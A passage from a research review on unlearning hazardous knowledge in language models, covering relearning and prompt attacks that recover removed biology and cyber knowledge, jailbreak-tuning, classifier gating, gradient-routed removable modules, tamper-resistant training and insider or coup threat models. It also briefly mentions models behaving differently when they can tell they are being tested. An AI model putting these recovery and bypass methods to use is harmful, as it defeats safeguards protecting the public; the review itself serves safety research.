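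Deeb and Roger don't claim that a low recovery rate proves removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some might not reveal the others. They tried to build a hard case for the test by training a model to hide certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98 per cent to 35 per cent after unlearning, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent. The test also works only on separate facts, not on a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest. It therefore can't cover much of what makes a model useful for a cyberattack.

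### Where the finding stands in 2026

The older methods have done no better in later tests. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, discussed below, found none that could prevent relearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), 60 examples from the forget set were enough to raise an NPO-unlearned Zephyr-7B from 26 to 63 per cent on WMDP biology. Deeb and Roger's test is still in use; *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), for example, applies it to newer methods.

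The results for RMU are harder to interpret. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended the WMDP benchmark into WMDP++, which adds attempts to extract the unlearned knowledge through prompts. None of the attacks used fine-tuning, but one used the weights to search for an effective prompt. The table shows biology scores for Llama-3-8B, which scored 69.1 per cent before unlearning. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, ELM trains a model to avoid sounding expert on a topic, and OrthoGrad tries to unlearn without disturbing what the model should keep.

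| Method | After unlearning | Under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 |

The unlearning methods RMU and SimNPO appear equally effective before the attack. The attack recovers most of the knowledge that SimNPO suppressed but almost none of what RMU suppressed, so Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU is much more robust. But when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to Llama 3 8B, retraining recovered most of the knowledge. RMU can therefore withstand prompts and still leave the knowledge in the weights.

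Even RMU's resistance to prompts is uncertain. Łucki and colleagues used optimised text to raise the score of the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 53.9. Diamant and colleagues attacked the same model with the same type of text and got only 36.4. A low score under attack therefore depends partly on how well the attacker tuned the attack.

RMU also did a great deal of damage to Llama-3-8B, whose general knowledge score fell from 60 to 40 per cent. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate 100 safe questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones, and the model's score on these fell from 100 per cent to 26, which is no better than guessing. No human expert checked the biology questions. The original model's perfect score suggests that the questions are easier than the doctoral level specified in the prompt, which if anything makes the drop more striking.

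In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tried the much simpler method of asking the model to reconsider its answers, without saying whether they were right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 66.9 per cent on WMDP biology before unlearning and 25.7 per cent after gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set. When asked to reconsider, it scored 48.0 per cent.

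In a second test, the researchers told the model when it was wrong and struck out the option it had chosen. Guessing among the three remaining options would get 33 per cent of these questions right, and the model got 66.8 per cent. A user who didn't know the answer couldn't give this feedback, so simply asking the model to reconsider is closer to ordinary use.

The RMU version's score hardly changed in either test. It scored 26.8 per cent when asked to reconsider, and 36.8 per cent on the questions with an option struck out. Pan and Wang attribute this to rigidity. When told that an answer was wrong, the original model almost always changed it, whereas the RMU version did so only 18 per cent of the time.

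The gradient ascent result has its own weakness, because unlearning had cut the model's general knowledge score from 57 per cent to 27, leaving it barely able to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Asking it to reconsider may have restored its general ability to answer questions. The request contained no biology, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights, but nobody would have deployed such a damaged model.

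### Why unlearned knowledge returns

The usual explanation is that unlearning changes what the model produces but not the associations it has stored. Hu and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. They then unlearned the lists until the model stopped producing the pair. Finally, they fine-tuned it on the beginnings of the lists, each cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in this training. As "Anthony" became more probable again, "Mark" also became more probable.

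Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them. Relearning restored the pair more often when that link was stronger. After 17 steps of relearning, the model produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23 per cent of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once. A hazardous fact that appears often in pretraining text might therefore be easier to revive than one that appears once, though a toy experiment with names is weak evidence for that.

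Other studies examine the model's internals. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning left activations in the first two thirds of the layers almost unchanged and altered them mainly near the output. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to suppress the target knowledge during unlearning while the knowledge remains. This fits Łucki and colleagues' finding that the knowledge reappeared when they cancelled a few directions. RMU acts on earlier layers than the output methods do, but it too adds something that a tester can remove.

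*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why training on unrelated text can bring back erased knowledge. It studied a network small enough to examine each weight. Erasure often moved the weights only a short distance, and later training on unrelated material moved them back along nearly the same line. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how related text can revive knowledge, but it covers only knowledge that came from fine-tuning.

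Researchers disagree about what makes a text effective at reviving unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues stress its relation to the unlearned material. In their experiment with names, training on lists of female names revived the unlearned pair 20 per cent of the time, and training on gibberish did so 9 per cent of the time. The title of *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead names syntax as the hidden driver. One of Pan and Wang's results also suggests that form matters. After unlearning by gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B scored 25.1 per cent on WMDP biology. The score rose to 31.3 per cent when the test followed a conversation of multiple-choice questions about sociology, but was 24.7 per cent when it followed a conversation about the hazardous topics in ordinary question-and-answer form. A service that screened customers' training data by subject would miss text that revived knowledge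 through its form.

Models may also store separate things in overlapping places. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study the threat this poses in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. Someone who wants a model to lose its knowledge of a brand or a medical concept could ask the provider to unlearn other items that share the target's internal representation. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the score for answers about the targets fell from 0.84 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, although nobody had asked to remove them. Across all the tests, unlearning overlapping items lowered the targets' score by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.05 for items picked at random.

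The paper studies damage, but its repair method also bears on recovery. The method retrains the model on the damaged items while suppressing the ones the provider meant to remove. In the same test, the removed items had fallen from 0.83 to 0.38, and the repair brought them back to 0.59 despite the suppression. If hazardous and harmless biology overlap in this way, a customer who restores the harmless part may unintentionally revive some of the hazardous part.

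### How much the recovery results prove

Nearly all of these models have seven or eight billion weights, far fewer than the most capable models are thought to have. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) includes models as large as Qwen3-32B, where retraining recovered 6 points after a variant of RMU. That result is weak evidence, because the evaluation classed the unlearning as having had no real effect to begin with. Larger models might store knowledge in ways that make it easier or harder to remove. Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading commercial model, whose weights outsiders can't get.

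The dependence on multiple-choice scores is a more serious problem, particularly for RMU. Łucki and colleagues found that, with their best opening texts, the model recovered most of the right answers but could still be unable to hold a conversation. Similarly, Hu and colleagues could easily get an RMU model to pick the right option again but couldn't get it to complete sentences properly. A right choice is good evidence that the information is in the weights, but someone planning an attack needs explanations. The evidence that explanations come back is better for gradient ascent and NPO, which Hu and colleagues tested with open questions.

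Some of what looks like recovery may also be new learning or general repair. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned its models on WMDP biology, holding back only the test questions, so they may have learned some of the subject from scratch. TRIAGE contains a clear case of repair. Gradient ascent had damaged Zephyr-7B's general abilities, and retraining raised its general accuracy from 26 to 55 per cent while it regained 16.5 points on the target questions.

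Reading a model's internal activity can mislead too. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) tested image classifiers that had unlearned a category such as aeroplanes. A simple classifier trained on their internal activity could still pick out the aeroplanes, but so could one trained on the activity of a network that was built without any aeroplane pictures, because features learned from other pictures were enough.

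These problems don't affect the best evidence. The dates in Deeb and Roger's test were not in the retraining data, and Łucki and colleagues recovered the performance lost to RMU without changing the model's weights. Whether the model retained the knowledge or relearned it quickly also matters less for the question of who is bound, because a person who can get the knowledge back for a few dollars is not bound in either case. It matters more to a developer deciding whether to look for a better unlearning method or to keep the material out of pretraining.

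### Whom this evidence reaches

The evidence applies most directly to anyone who holds the weights. A person who downloads or steals a model unlearned by one of these methods can fine-tune it on a handful of harmless documents, without needing the original model or any hazardous text. An engineer with access to the file can do the same.

On this view, the developer's leadership could also recover the knowledge, as could a state that can compel them. They would normally have easier ways to get it, such as using the original weights. But even if the company had deleted those weights and the forget set to bind itself, the unlearned model would still contain most of the knowledge, so the deletion would achieve little.

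It is less certain whether unlearning binds a customer who can fine-tune the model through the developer's service. Hu and colleagues had this customer in mind. The customer could fine-tune on background articles from the public web, which would pass a check for hazardous training data. Li and colleagues advise running the unlearning again after a customer's fine-tuning, but none of these experiments tried that.

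A user who can only send prompts to a closed model may find hidden knowledge harder to recover. The opening texts that worked for Łucki and colleagues are only prompts, but finding them took access to the weights. Diamant and colleagues also tried two attacks that work through conversation alone. Against the OrthoGrad version of Llama-3-8B, the attack that used the weights reached 62.5 per cent, while both conversational attacks stayed at 24.7. But one conversational attack raised the ELM version of Zephyr-7B from 27 to 54 per cent, and Pan and Wang needed only a request to reconsider. A developer that chooses its method carefully may still be able to keep knowledge from this user by hiding it, as long as the weights stay private.

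## The view that removal binds only those downstream of the developer

Even if an unlearning method really erased hazardous knowledge, so that fine-tuning couldn't easily restore it, the developer would still run it on a copy, keep the original unless someone deleted it, and decide which customers received which version. The removal would constrain everyone except those with access to the original.

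This holds however good the removal method is. A better method makes it harder to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the reduced copy, but the developer can go back to the original model instead, which takes almost no effort.

More thorough removal therefore increases the inequality between the developer and outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazardous project takes 100 weeks without a model's help and 40 weeks with it. If everyone has the full model, everyone needs 40 weeks. If the developer keeps the full model and releases a copy whose knowledge outsiders can restore in a week, outsiders need 41 weeks and the developer still needs 40. If outsiders can't restore the knowledge at all, they need 100 weeks, and the developer's lead grows from one week to 60.

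But removal doesn't make the developer any faster, and outsiders are slower only compared with a world in which everyone has the full model. If the developer had kept the model private, outsiders would also have needed 100 weeks, and they would have lacked its harmless uses too. The developer's lead comes from training the model, and removal lets it release the model without giving up that lead.

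The argument applies best to unlearning, because a developer that instead filters hazardous text out of its pretraining data has no unfiltered version of the model to use unless it trains one.

### Designers and those who can coerce them

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call misuse by designers "the most straightforward scenario" for a catastrophe with an aligned system. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, hypothetical future AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. Such a system is always aligned to some group, and anyone who can later apply the alignment techniques can realign it to another group.

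Designers also have tools that customers lack, such as representation engineering, which inserts patterns into a model's internal activity to make the model more or less honest, for example. Only the designers of a closed model can access that activity, and adapting AI systems is their profession.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a malevolent government, corporation or dictator could force a developer to adapt its system for misuse, and would have strong reasons to. A developer that has kept the weights from before the removal can comply by handing over a file. Otherwise it has to rebuild the capability, which takes time and requires skilled staff to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

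Removal affects designers and weight thieves differently, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put them in the same category. A thief who has only a copy from which the hazardous knowledge has been thoroughly removed can get the model to stop refusing requests for help with a weapon, but it will still lack the knowledge needed to help.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine representation engineering, training on feedback about a model's answers and, briefly, robustness. They acknowledge that this is a small part of the field, and they don't assess unlearning. Their argument that alignment helps misusers by making a system easier to steer doesn't apply to removal, which makes one copy less capable without changing the developer's control. Their account of who holds the controls does apply, because a developer that can retrain a model at will can also decide which version of it to run.

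### Exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how a lead of this kind could turn into political power. It considers AI well beyond the systems of April 2025, which surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. If everyone had such AI, rival groups could keep one another in check. Forethought warns that a few executives or officials could have it while nobody else did.

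Some of that inequality already existed. Forethought reports that employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, some months before the public received more restricted versions. Many employees have this access for now, but Forethought expects fewer to have it in future, because companies will restrict their most dangerous capabilities even internally and will need fewer human researchers once AI systems can do AI research. The chief executive might escape the restrictions by demanding unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state might do the same, citing national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either of them.

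Forethought also strongly advises against letting a single actor have a dangerous capability. It prefers to share such capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors, government safety institutes and both branches of government, and to have more than one of them monitor the use. Letting no one have the capability is acceptable only if nobody can get around the guardrails, since otherwise one actor could end up being the only one with it.

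Forethought's warning is about guardrails in general, but it applies closely to removal. A company may announce that it has removed weapons knowledge from its model, and the public may conclude that no one has it. If the company can restore the knowledge, this is the arrangement Forethought most wants to avoid.

### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic says the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Filters outside the model, called classifiers, screen what people ask Fable 5. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one.

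Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity classifiers for Mythos 5's users but keeps the biology and chemistry safeguards on. It planned the reverse for a small number of vetted biology researchers.

This is gating, not unlearning. Fable 5's weights hold everything that Mythos 5's do, so anyone who stole the public model would also have the restricted one. Gating also doesn't bind Anthropic, which runs the classifiers and decides whom they apply to. After the launch, the company suspended access to both models for a time and then restored it.

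The main reason to prefer a gate is that defenders need some of the same knowledge as attackers. Repairing a software vulnerability requires finding it first, as does exploiting it. Forethought recommends that the people who secure critical systems get powerful cyber capabilities before anyone else. A developer that removed this knowledge from its model after training, or trained the model on less cybersecurity material, would have less to offer them.

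Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested its models on the design of adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies. The models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than sophisticated models built specifically for proteins did. The skill is useful for treating disease, but Anthropic warns that it could also enable malicious users to design dangerous viruses. It's hard to see how a developer could remove the harmful use and keep the medical one.

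A gate is also easier to adjust than removal, because a developer that had removed too much biology from a model would have to change the weights again. Anthropic set its classifiers to err on the side of caution so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and said it would narrow them as it learned from their errors. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, went to the weaker model, but according to Anthropic more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch.

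The disadvantage is that a jailbreak might get a request past the classifiers. Anthropic reports that an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The company thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all jailbreaks, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch the people using them.

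### Steering knowledge into weights that a developer can delete

A developer might want lasting removal of hazardous knowledge from the public's copy of a model, but a full version for defenders. It could train two models, but for the largest ones a second training run costs too much. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a way to get both versions from one run. It concentrates hazardous knowledge in a known part of the network during pretraining, so that the developer can cut that part out of the public's copy.

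For each training passage, the training software computes a small change to every weight. Together, these changes are called the *gradient*. Normally the software makes all of them, but gradient routing blocks some, depending on how someone has labelled the passage.

A toy network with two weights, *core* and *module*, shows why this helps. The network's output is the sum of the two weights. Training on general text has already set the core to 2, and the module is at 0. A virology passage then has a target output of 5, so the network's output is 3 too low.

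Ordinary training splits the correction between the two weights, which raises the core to 3.5 and the module to 1.5. If the developer deletes the module, the output on virology is 3.5, and half of what the network learned remains. Gradient routing lets only the module change, so the module rises to 3 while the core stays at 2. If the developer then deletes the module, the output returns to 2, its value before the network saw any virology. If the developer leaves the module in place, the output is 5.

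Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and real text doesn't divide so neatly into subjects, so experiments are needed to find out how cleanly this works.

### How hard the removed knowledge is to relearn

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version called *Selective GradienT Masking* (SGTM). They trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which let a model draw on earlier words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process the result.

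Passages labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other text, the software switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining text trained all the weights in the usual way. At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

They then fine-tuned the model on an even mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. They did the same with an RMU model and with two models trained on filtered data, one with a weak filter that dropped only the biology articles and one with a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

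| Model | Fine-tuning steps to regain biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The attacker needed seven times as many training steps to restore biology knowledge after SGTM as after RMU. The original corpus held about 137 million tokens of biology text, 3.7 per cent of its 3.7 billion tokens. Against SGTM the attacker needed roughly two thirds of that amount, which is close to learning the subject again. Against RMU the attacker needed about a tenth, which fits the evidence that RMU leaves most of the knowledge in the weights. SGTM did no better than strict filtering on this test and only slightly better than weak filtering.

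It copes with wrong labels better than filtering does. No classifier finds every hazardous passage, and a filtered model learns from whatever gets through. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved weights have encoded some Spanish from the labelled text, the unlabelled text mostly changes those same weights.

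The post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* had made the same case for routing, but a commenter expected earlier layers to learn the dangerous knowledge too, as training signals passed back through the designated weights. SGTM prevents this for labelled text, which can change only the designated weights. Unlabelled text can still change the other weights, although little Spanish seems to have leaked that way.

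These results come from very small models and ordinary encyclopaedia biology. The models were too small for a test like WMDP to be informative, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect what a person could do with their help. SGTM also slowed general learning by about 5 per cent. Shilov and colleagues expect it to be as vulnerable as filtering to someone who pastes the missing information into a prompt.

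### Modules for four subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* also uses gradient routing to create removable modules, in a version called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). SGTM reserves part of the existing network, while GRAM adds modules to every layer. Each active module adds its output to the core network's, as in the toy example.

For the main test, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The virology module learned from every batch of virology text, and the core learned from about half of those batches, which made the model better at virology but left more of the subject in the core. On about a fifth of the general batches, the software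 switched on a module at random so that the core would learn to work with or without one.

The researchers scored each model by *compute ratio*, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a text equally well. A score of 1 means the model matches one trained on everything, and 0.5 means it matches that model halfway through training.

In a preliminary experiment on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters with the module for them switched on, the same as a model trained with those stories. On stories about deadlines, whose module was off, it scored 0.61, while a model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65. Neither score was near zero because a model trained on many other stories can predict much of a story about a deadline. Deleting a module can remove knowledge specific to a subject, but the model keeps what it learned about that subject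 from general text.

On the realistic data, GRAM again came close to separately filtered models in both what it kept and what it lost. When half the training data had no labels, it removed the four subjects much better than filtering did, with an average score of 0.60 on them against 0.85. The researchers then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size. Larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects, but the researchers note in their summary that larger models are still better at those subjects in absolute terms.

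The evidence on recovery is weaker than the evidence on removal. The attacker in these tests had about half a million tokens on each subject, compared with the 92 million that Shilov and colleagues needed to restore biology. The researchers call this a limited adversary and expect that one with much more data or computing power could partly recover the knowledge. They also kept the attacker's data the same size while the models and their training sets grew, so some of the apparent gain in resistance comes from the attack becoming relatively smaller. GRAM did resist the attack better than MaxEnt, an unlearning method. The same small amount of fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's effects.

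Nobody yet knows whether the modules would stay separate during the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### The module that the developer keeps

To delete a module, the developer has to know exactly which weights hold the knowledge, and that is all it needs to know to save a copy of them. In the GRAM experiments, a number between zero and one controlled how much each module contributed. Raising it from zero to one restored performance on the module's subject to the level of an ordinary model and left general performance unchanged.

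Removing a module makes its knowledge much harder to recover for an outsider than for a developer that kept the module. An outsider who has only the core must find hazardous text and teach the model a subject it has largely lost, while the developer only has to change one setting. The gap is much smaller with poor unlearning, because anyone who has the weights can easily undo it. So the better the modules isolate a subject, the more the effect of removing one depends on who still has it.

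GRAM also lets a developer that wants a safe public model get the most capable version without a separate training run. One of the sixteen configurations has every module on, and its virology performance held up even though the model had never trained with all of them on at once.

Selling the full version of a model may weaken the removal itself. In SGTM's standard setting, the full version, with its reserved weights still in place, did only about as well at biology as an ordinary model after 15 per cent of its training, so it would have been of little use to a vetted laboratory. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser setting that let biology text change more of the network, and the full version then did as well as an ordinary model after 70 per cent of its training. But once the reserved weights were deleted, the public version did as well as an ordinary model after 12 per cent, compared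 with 5 per cent for a weakly filtered model. A developer that wants to sell the full version therefore has a reason to loosen the setting, which leaves more of the hazardous knowledge in the public version.

Developers can have legitimate reasons to keep a module. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* suggests keeping one for what a model knows about its own tests, and turning it down to see whether the model behaves differently when it can't tell it is being tested. Vetted laboratories need virology knowledge, and network defenders need cybersecurity knowledge. All of these uses require someone to be able to switch the module back on.

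### Outsiders, thieves and traces

One reply accepts that removal doesn't bind the developer but holds that this matters little. A popular model has millions of users and its developer has perhaps thousands of staff, so most people who would misuse it are probably outsiders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it almost certain that some users have bad intentions. If removal stops most of these users, it prevents harm even though the developer's chief executive can still use the original model.

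That is a good reason to remove hazardous knowledge. But the reply rests on the number of people bound, and some people could do far more harm than others. Forethought worries about very small groups, perhaps one person, with the best capabilities and a great deal of computing power. Removal could therefore greatly reduce the risk of terrorism without reducing the risk of a coup.

Removal also binds a thief who finds only the reduced copy. This is an advantage over gating, but it depends on where the developer keeps the removed modules. A company that serves many customers from one GRAM model might leave every module in the file and switch them on only for approved customers. A thief who took that file would get everything. To bind the thief, the developer must delete the modules from the copies it serves to the public and store them somewhere better protected.

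| Arrangement | What a thief of the public model gets | How the developer gets the full capability |
|---|---|---|
| One model behind classifiers | The full capability | Turns the classifiers off |
| Unlearned copy, original stored elsewhere | Knowledge that is mostly hidden and cheap to recover | Opens the original |
| Modules in the file, switched off for most customers | The full capability | Switches the modules on |
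| Modules deleted from the public copy, stored elsewhere | A reduced model that small tests suggest is costly to restore | Puts the modules back |

The GRAM researchers suggest that developers could delete hazardous modules before an open-weight release. If a developer did that but kept the modules, the removal would hold only as long as it kept them secret. In the 800-million-weight GRAM model, each module had 49 million weights, about 6 per cent of the total. Because a module's output is added to the core's, one stolen module could probably restore the knowledge to every unmodified copy of the core already in circulation, and the developer couldn't recall those copies.

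The last reply is that an employee who wants to restore a removed capability has to act, and other people may notice. Forethought proposes measures that would help them notice. Companies could make models without guardrails available only through a service that logs every request, or require several people to approve access. They could also take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training, store it in several safe places and check regularly that nobody has altered the model.

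How visible a trace an insider leaves depends on how they restore the capability. Training a new model occupies a large computing cluster for a long time. Fine-tuning is less conspicuous, and Forethought notes that technical staff fine-tune models all the time for research, so one more run may go unnoticed. Opening a stored copy of the original model or switching on a module leaves only an entry in an access log. A fingerprint of the public model wouldn't reveal either, because that model's weights stay the same.

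Leaders are harder to catch than employees because they can change the rules, so Forethought wants security that holds against even the most senior executives. It concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards, but it expects many people who might seize power to be opportunists who would act only if they had easy access to the means. Such a person might never order a long training run that colleagues would question, but might well use a full version of the model already on the company's servers.

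## Can unlearning be made to withstand further training?

Most of the methods that failed the recovery experiments of 2024 were designed to remove knowledge from a model, not to stop someone with the weights from training it back in. Researchers have since built methods meant to prevent that retraining. If one of them works, the removal will bind anyone who has the weights, even after the model is released or stolen.

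### The attacker moves second

The problem is a game with two players. The defender chooses the weights and releases them. The attacker, who can read every number in the file, then fine-tunes the model within some budget, and the defender can't respond. In symbols, the defender looks for weights that achieve

min over θ of [ max over *a* in A(B) of H(*a*(θ)) + λ · R(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the released weights, and *a* is an attack that changes them to *a*(θ). A(B) is the set of attacks possible within the budget B. H measures how much hazardous knowledge a model shows, for example by its WMDP score. R measures how much other ability the released model has lost, and λ sets how much the defender cares about that loss. The inner maximum is the best the attacker can do against given weights. For the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that make this best attack as weak as possible. Without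 R, the defender could succeed by releasing random weights.

The attacker's compute budget has to have a limit, because an attacker with enough computing power could simply train a new model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) therefore exclude attackers who would use a significant fraction of the compute needed for the original training. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit.

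The maximum score is hard to find because nobody can try every attack. Researchers try some and often report the average, which can be misleading. Suppose three attacks bring one model's score to 26, 27 and 67 per cent, and another's to 45 per cent each time. The first model has the better average, because 40 is lower than 45. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and the best attack brings the first model's score to 67 per cent, compared with 45 for the second.

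### Training against simulated attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, *Tampering Attack Resistance* (TAR), was the first prominent attempt to solve this problem for large language models. It begins with ordinary unlearning, by a method similar to RMU, followed by repeated rounds of simulated attack. In each round, TAR briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would, and measures how well the copy predicts such text. It then adjusts the starting weights to make the same attack less effective. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the end of a training run would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

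This replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over the attacks that the defender simulates:

min over θ of [ average over *a* in A_train of L(*a*(θ)) + λ · R(θ) ]

A_train is the set of simulated attacks, and L is a training score that stands in for hazardous knowledge.

The choice of L mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the model to maximize the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell quickly, so the attacker still recovered the knowledge. Training the attacked copy to be as unsure as possible about the next token worked better. After enough cycles, this held the simulated attacker back for its whole run.

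TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology, many of them unlike the simulated ones. The model scored 70.5 per cent on WMDP biology before any unlearning and 28.1 after TAR. The attacks raised the TAR model's score to 35.2 on average, whereas they raised an RMU model's score from 31.2 to 64.9. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points, compared with 1.5 for RMU.

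An average of 35.2 per cent could include some successful attacks. In a hypothetical case, twenty attacks that reached 26 per cent and six that reached 66 would produce the same average. Tamirisa and colleagues report that nearly all the attacks ended near chance, but that TAR was less reliable against some kinds, including fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. They thought later work could fix these gaps.

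### The same attack, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the TAR model its inventors had published and an earlier defence, Representation Noising (RepNoise), which pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. RepNoise's inventors had reported that a model treated with RepNoise still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

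Qi and colleagues reran the attack on RepNoise five times with the same model, code and data, but shuffled the order of the training examples each time. In two of the original set-ups, the most successful run left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. TAR could also fail when they repeated its inventors' attacks with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a training run.

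Other small changes had similar effects. The researchers used different software to run the same attack, altered the fine-tuning slightly, or changed the standard wording around the test questions. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the defences were said to resist.

At the time, TAR's inventors claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version of their paper claims hundreds.

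Such claims can matter for legal liability. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that developers have a duty under tort law to take reasonable care, and might become liable if malicious people can easily adapt their models to cause serious harm. A developer could cite a tamper-resistant safeguard as evidence of care. Qi and colleagues want claims about such safeguards to be as narrow as the ratings on safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

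Outside tests of methods newer than TAR and RepNoise have also been discouraging. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues found that a method's inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the most anyone else has confirmed is resistance to several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

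*TamperBench* (2026) tests different defences against the same set of attacks, because studies that each choose their own attacks and measures are hard to compare. It found that defences added after pretraining were largely unsuccessful. The most severe attack was usually *jailbreak-tuning*, which fine-tunes a model to respond to jailbreak prompts. This attack targets a model's willingness to answer, so the result may be better evidence about refusals than about missing knowledge.

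Developers of open-weight models seldom publish such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that the leading developers thoroughly evaluate what their models can do after someone removes the safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release.

### Unlearning in the minor directions

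The most promising recent results come from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), which offers an explanation of why fine-tuning undoes unlearning so easily and a method based on that explanation.

A model's activations vary from passage to passage, much more in some directions than in others. Suppose each token had only two activations, and across many biology passages the first ranged from −10 to 10 and the second from −1 to 1. The first would be the *dominant component* and the second a *minor component*. In Llama-3.1-8B, each token has 4,096 activations in a layer, and a few dominant components account for most of the variation.

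The researchers measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each component, and how much of that movement a later attack reversed. The usual methods mostly changed the dominant components. Fine-tuning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

Their explanation is that dominant components carry what many passages on a subject have in common, so training on almost any of them pushes the model back in the same direction. Minor components carry details specific to one passage. Training on other passages pushes them in conflicting directions, so the pushes largely cancel out.

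With some simplifying assumptions, the researchers derive a formula for the share of the change along component *k* that an attacker reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σ*ₖ*² · T)

T is the number of fine-tuning steps, σ*ₖ*² is how much the activations vary along the component, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* · σ*ₖ*² is 0.05 for a dominant component and 0.0005 for a minor one. After 100 steps, the attacker has reversed 99 per cent of the change in the dominant component and 5 per cent of the change in the minor one. After 10,000 steps, the attacker has reversed 99 per cent of the change in the minor component too. By this formula, the method delays the attacker by a number of steps inversely proportional to σ*ₖ*².

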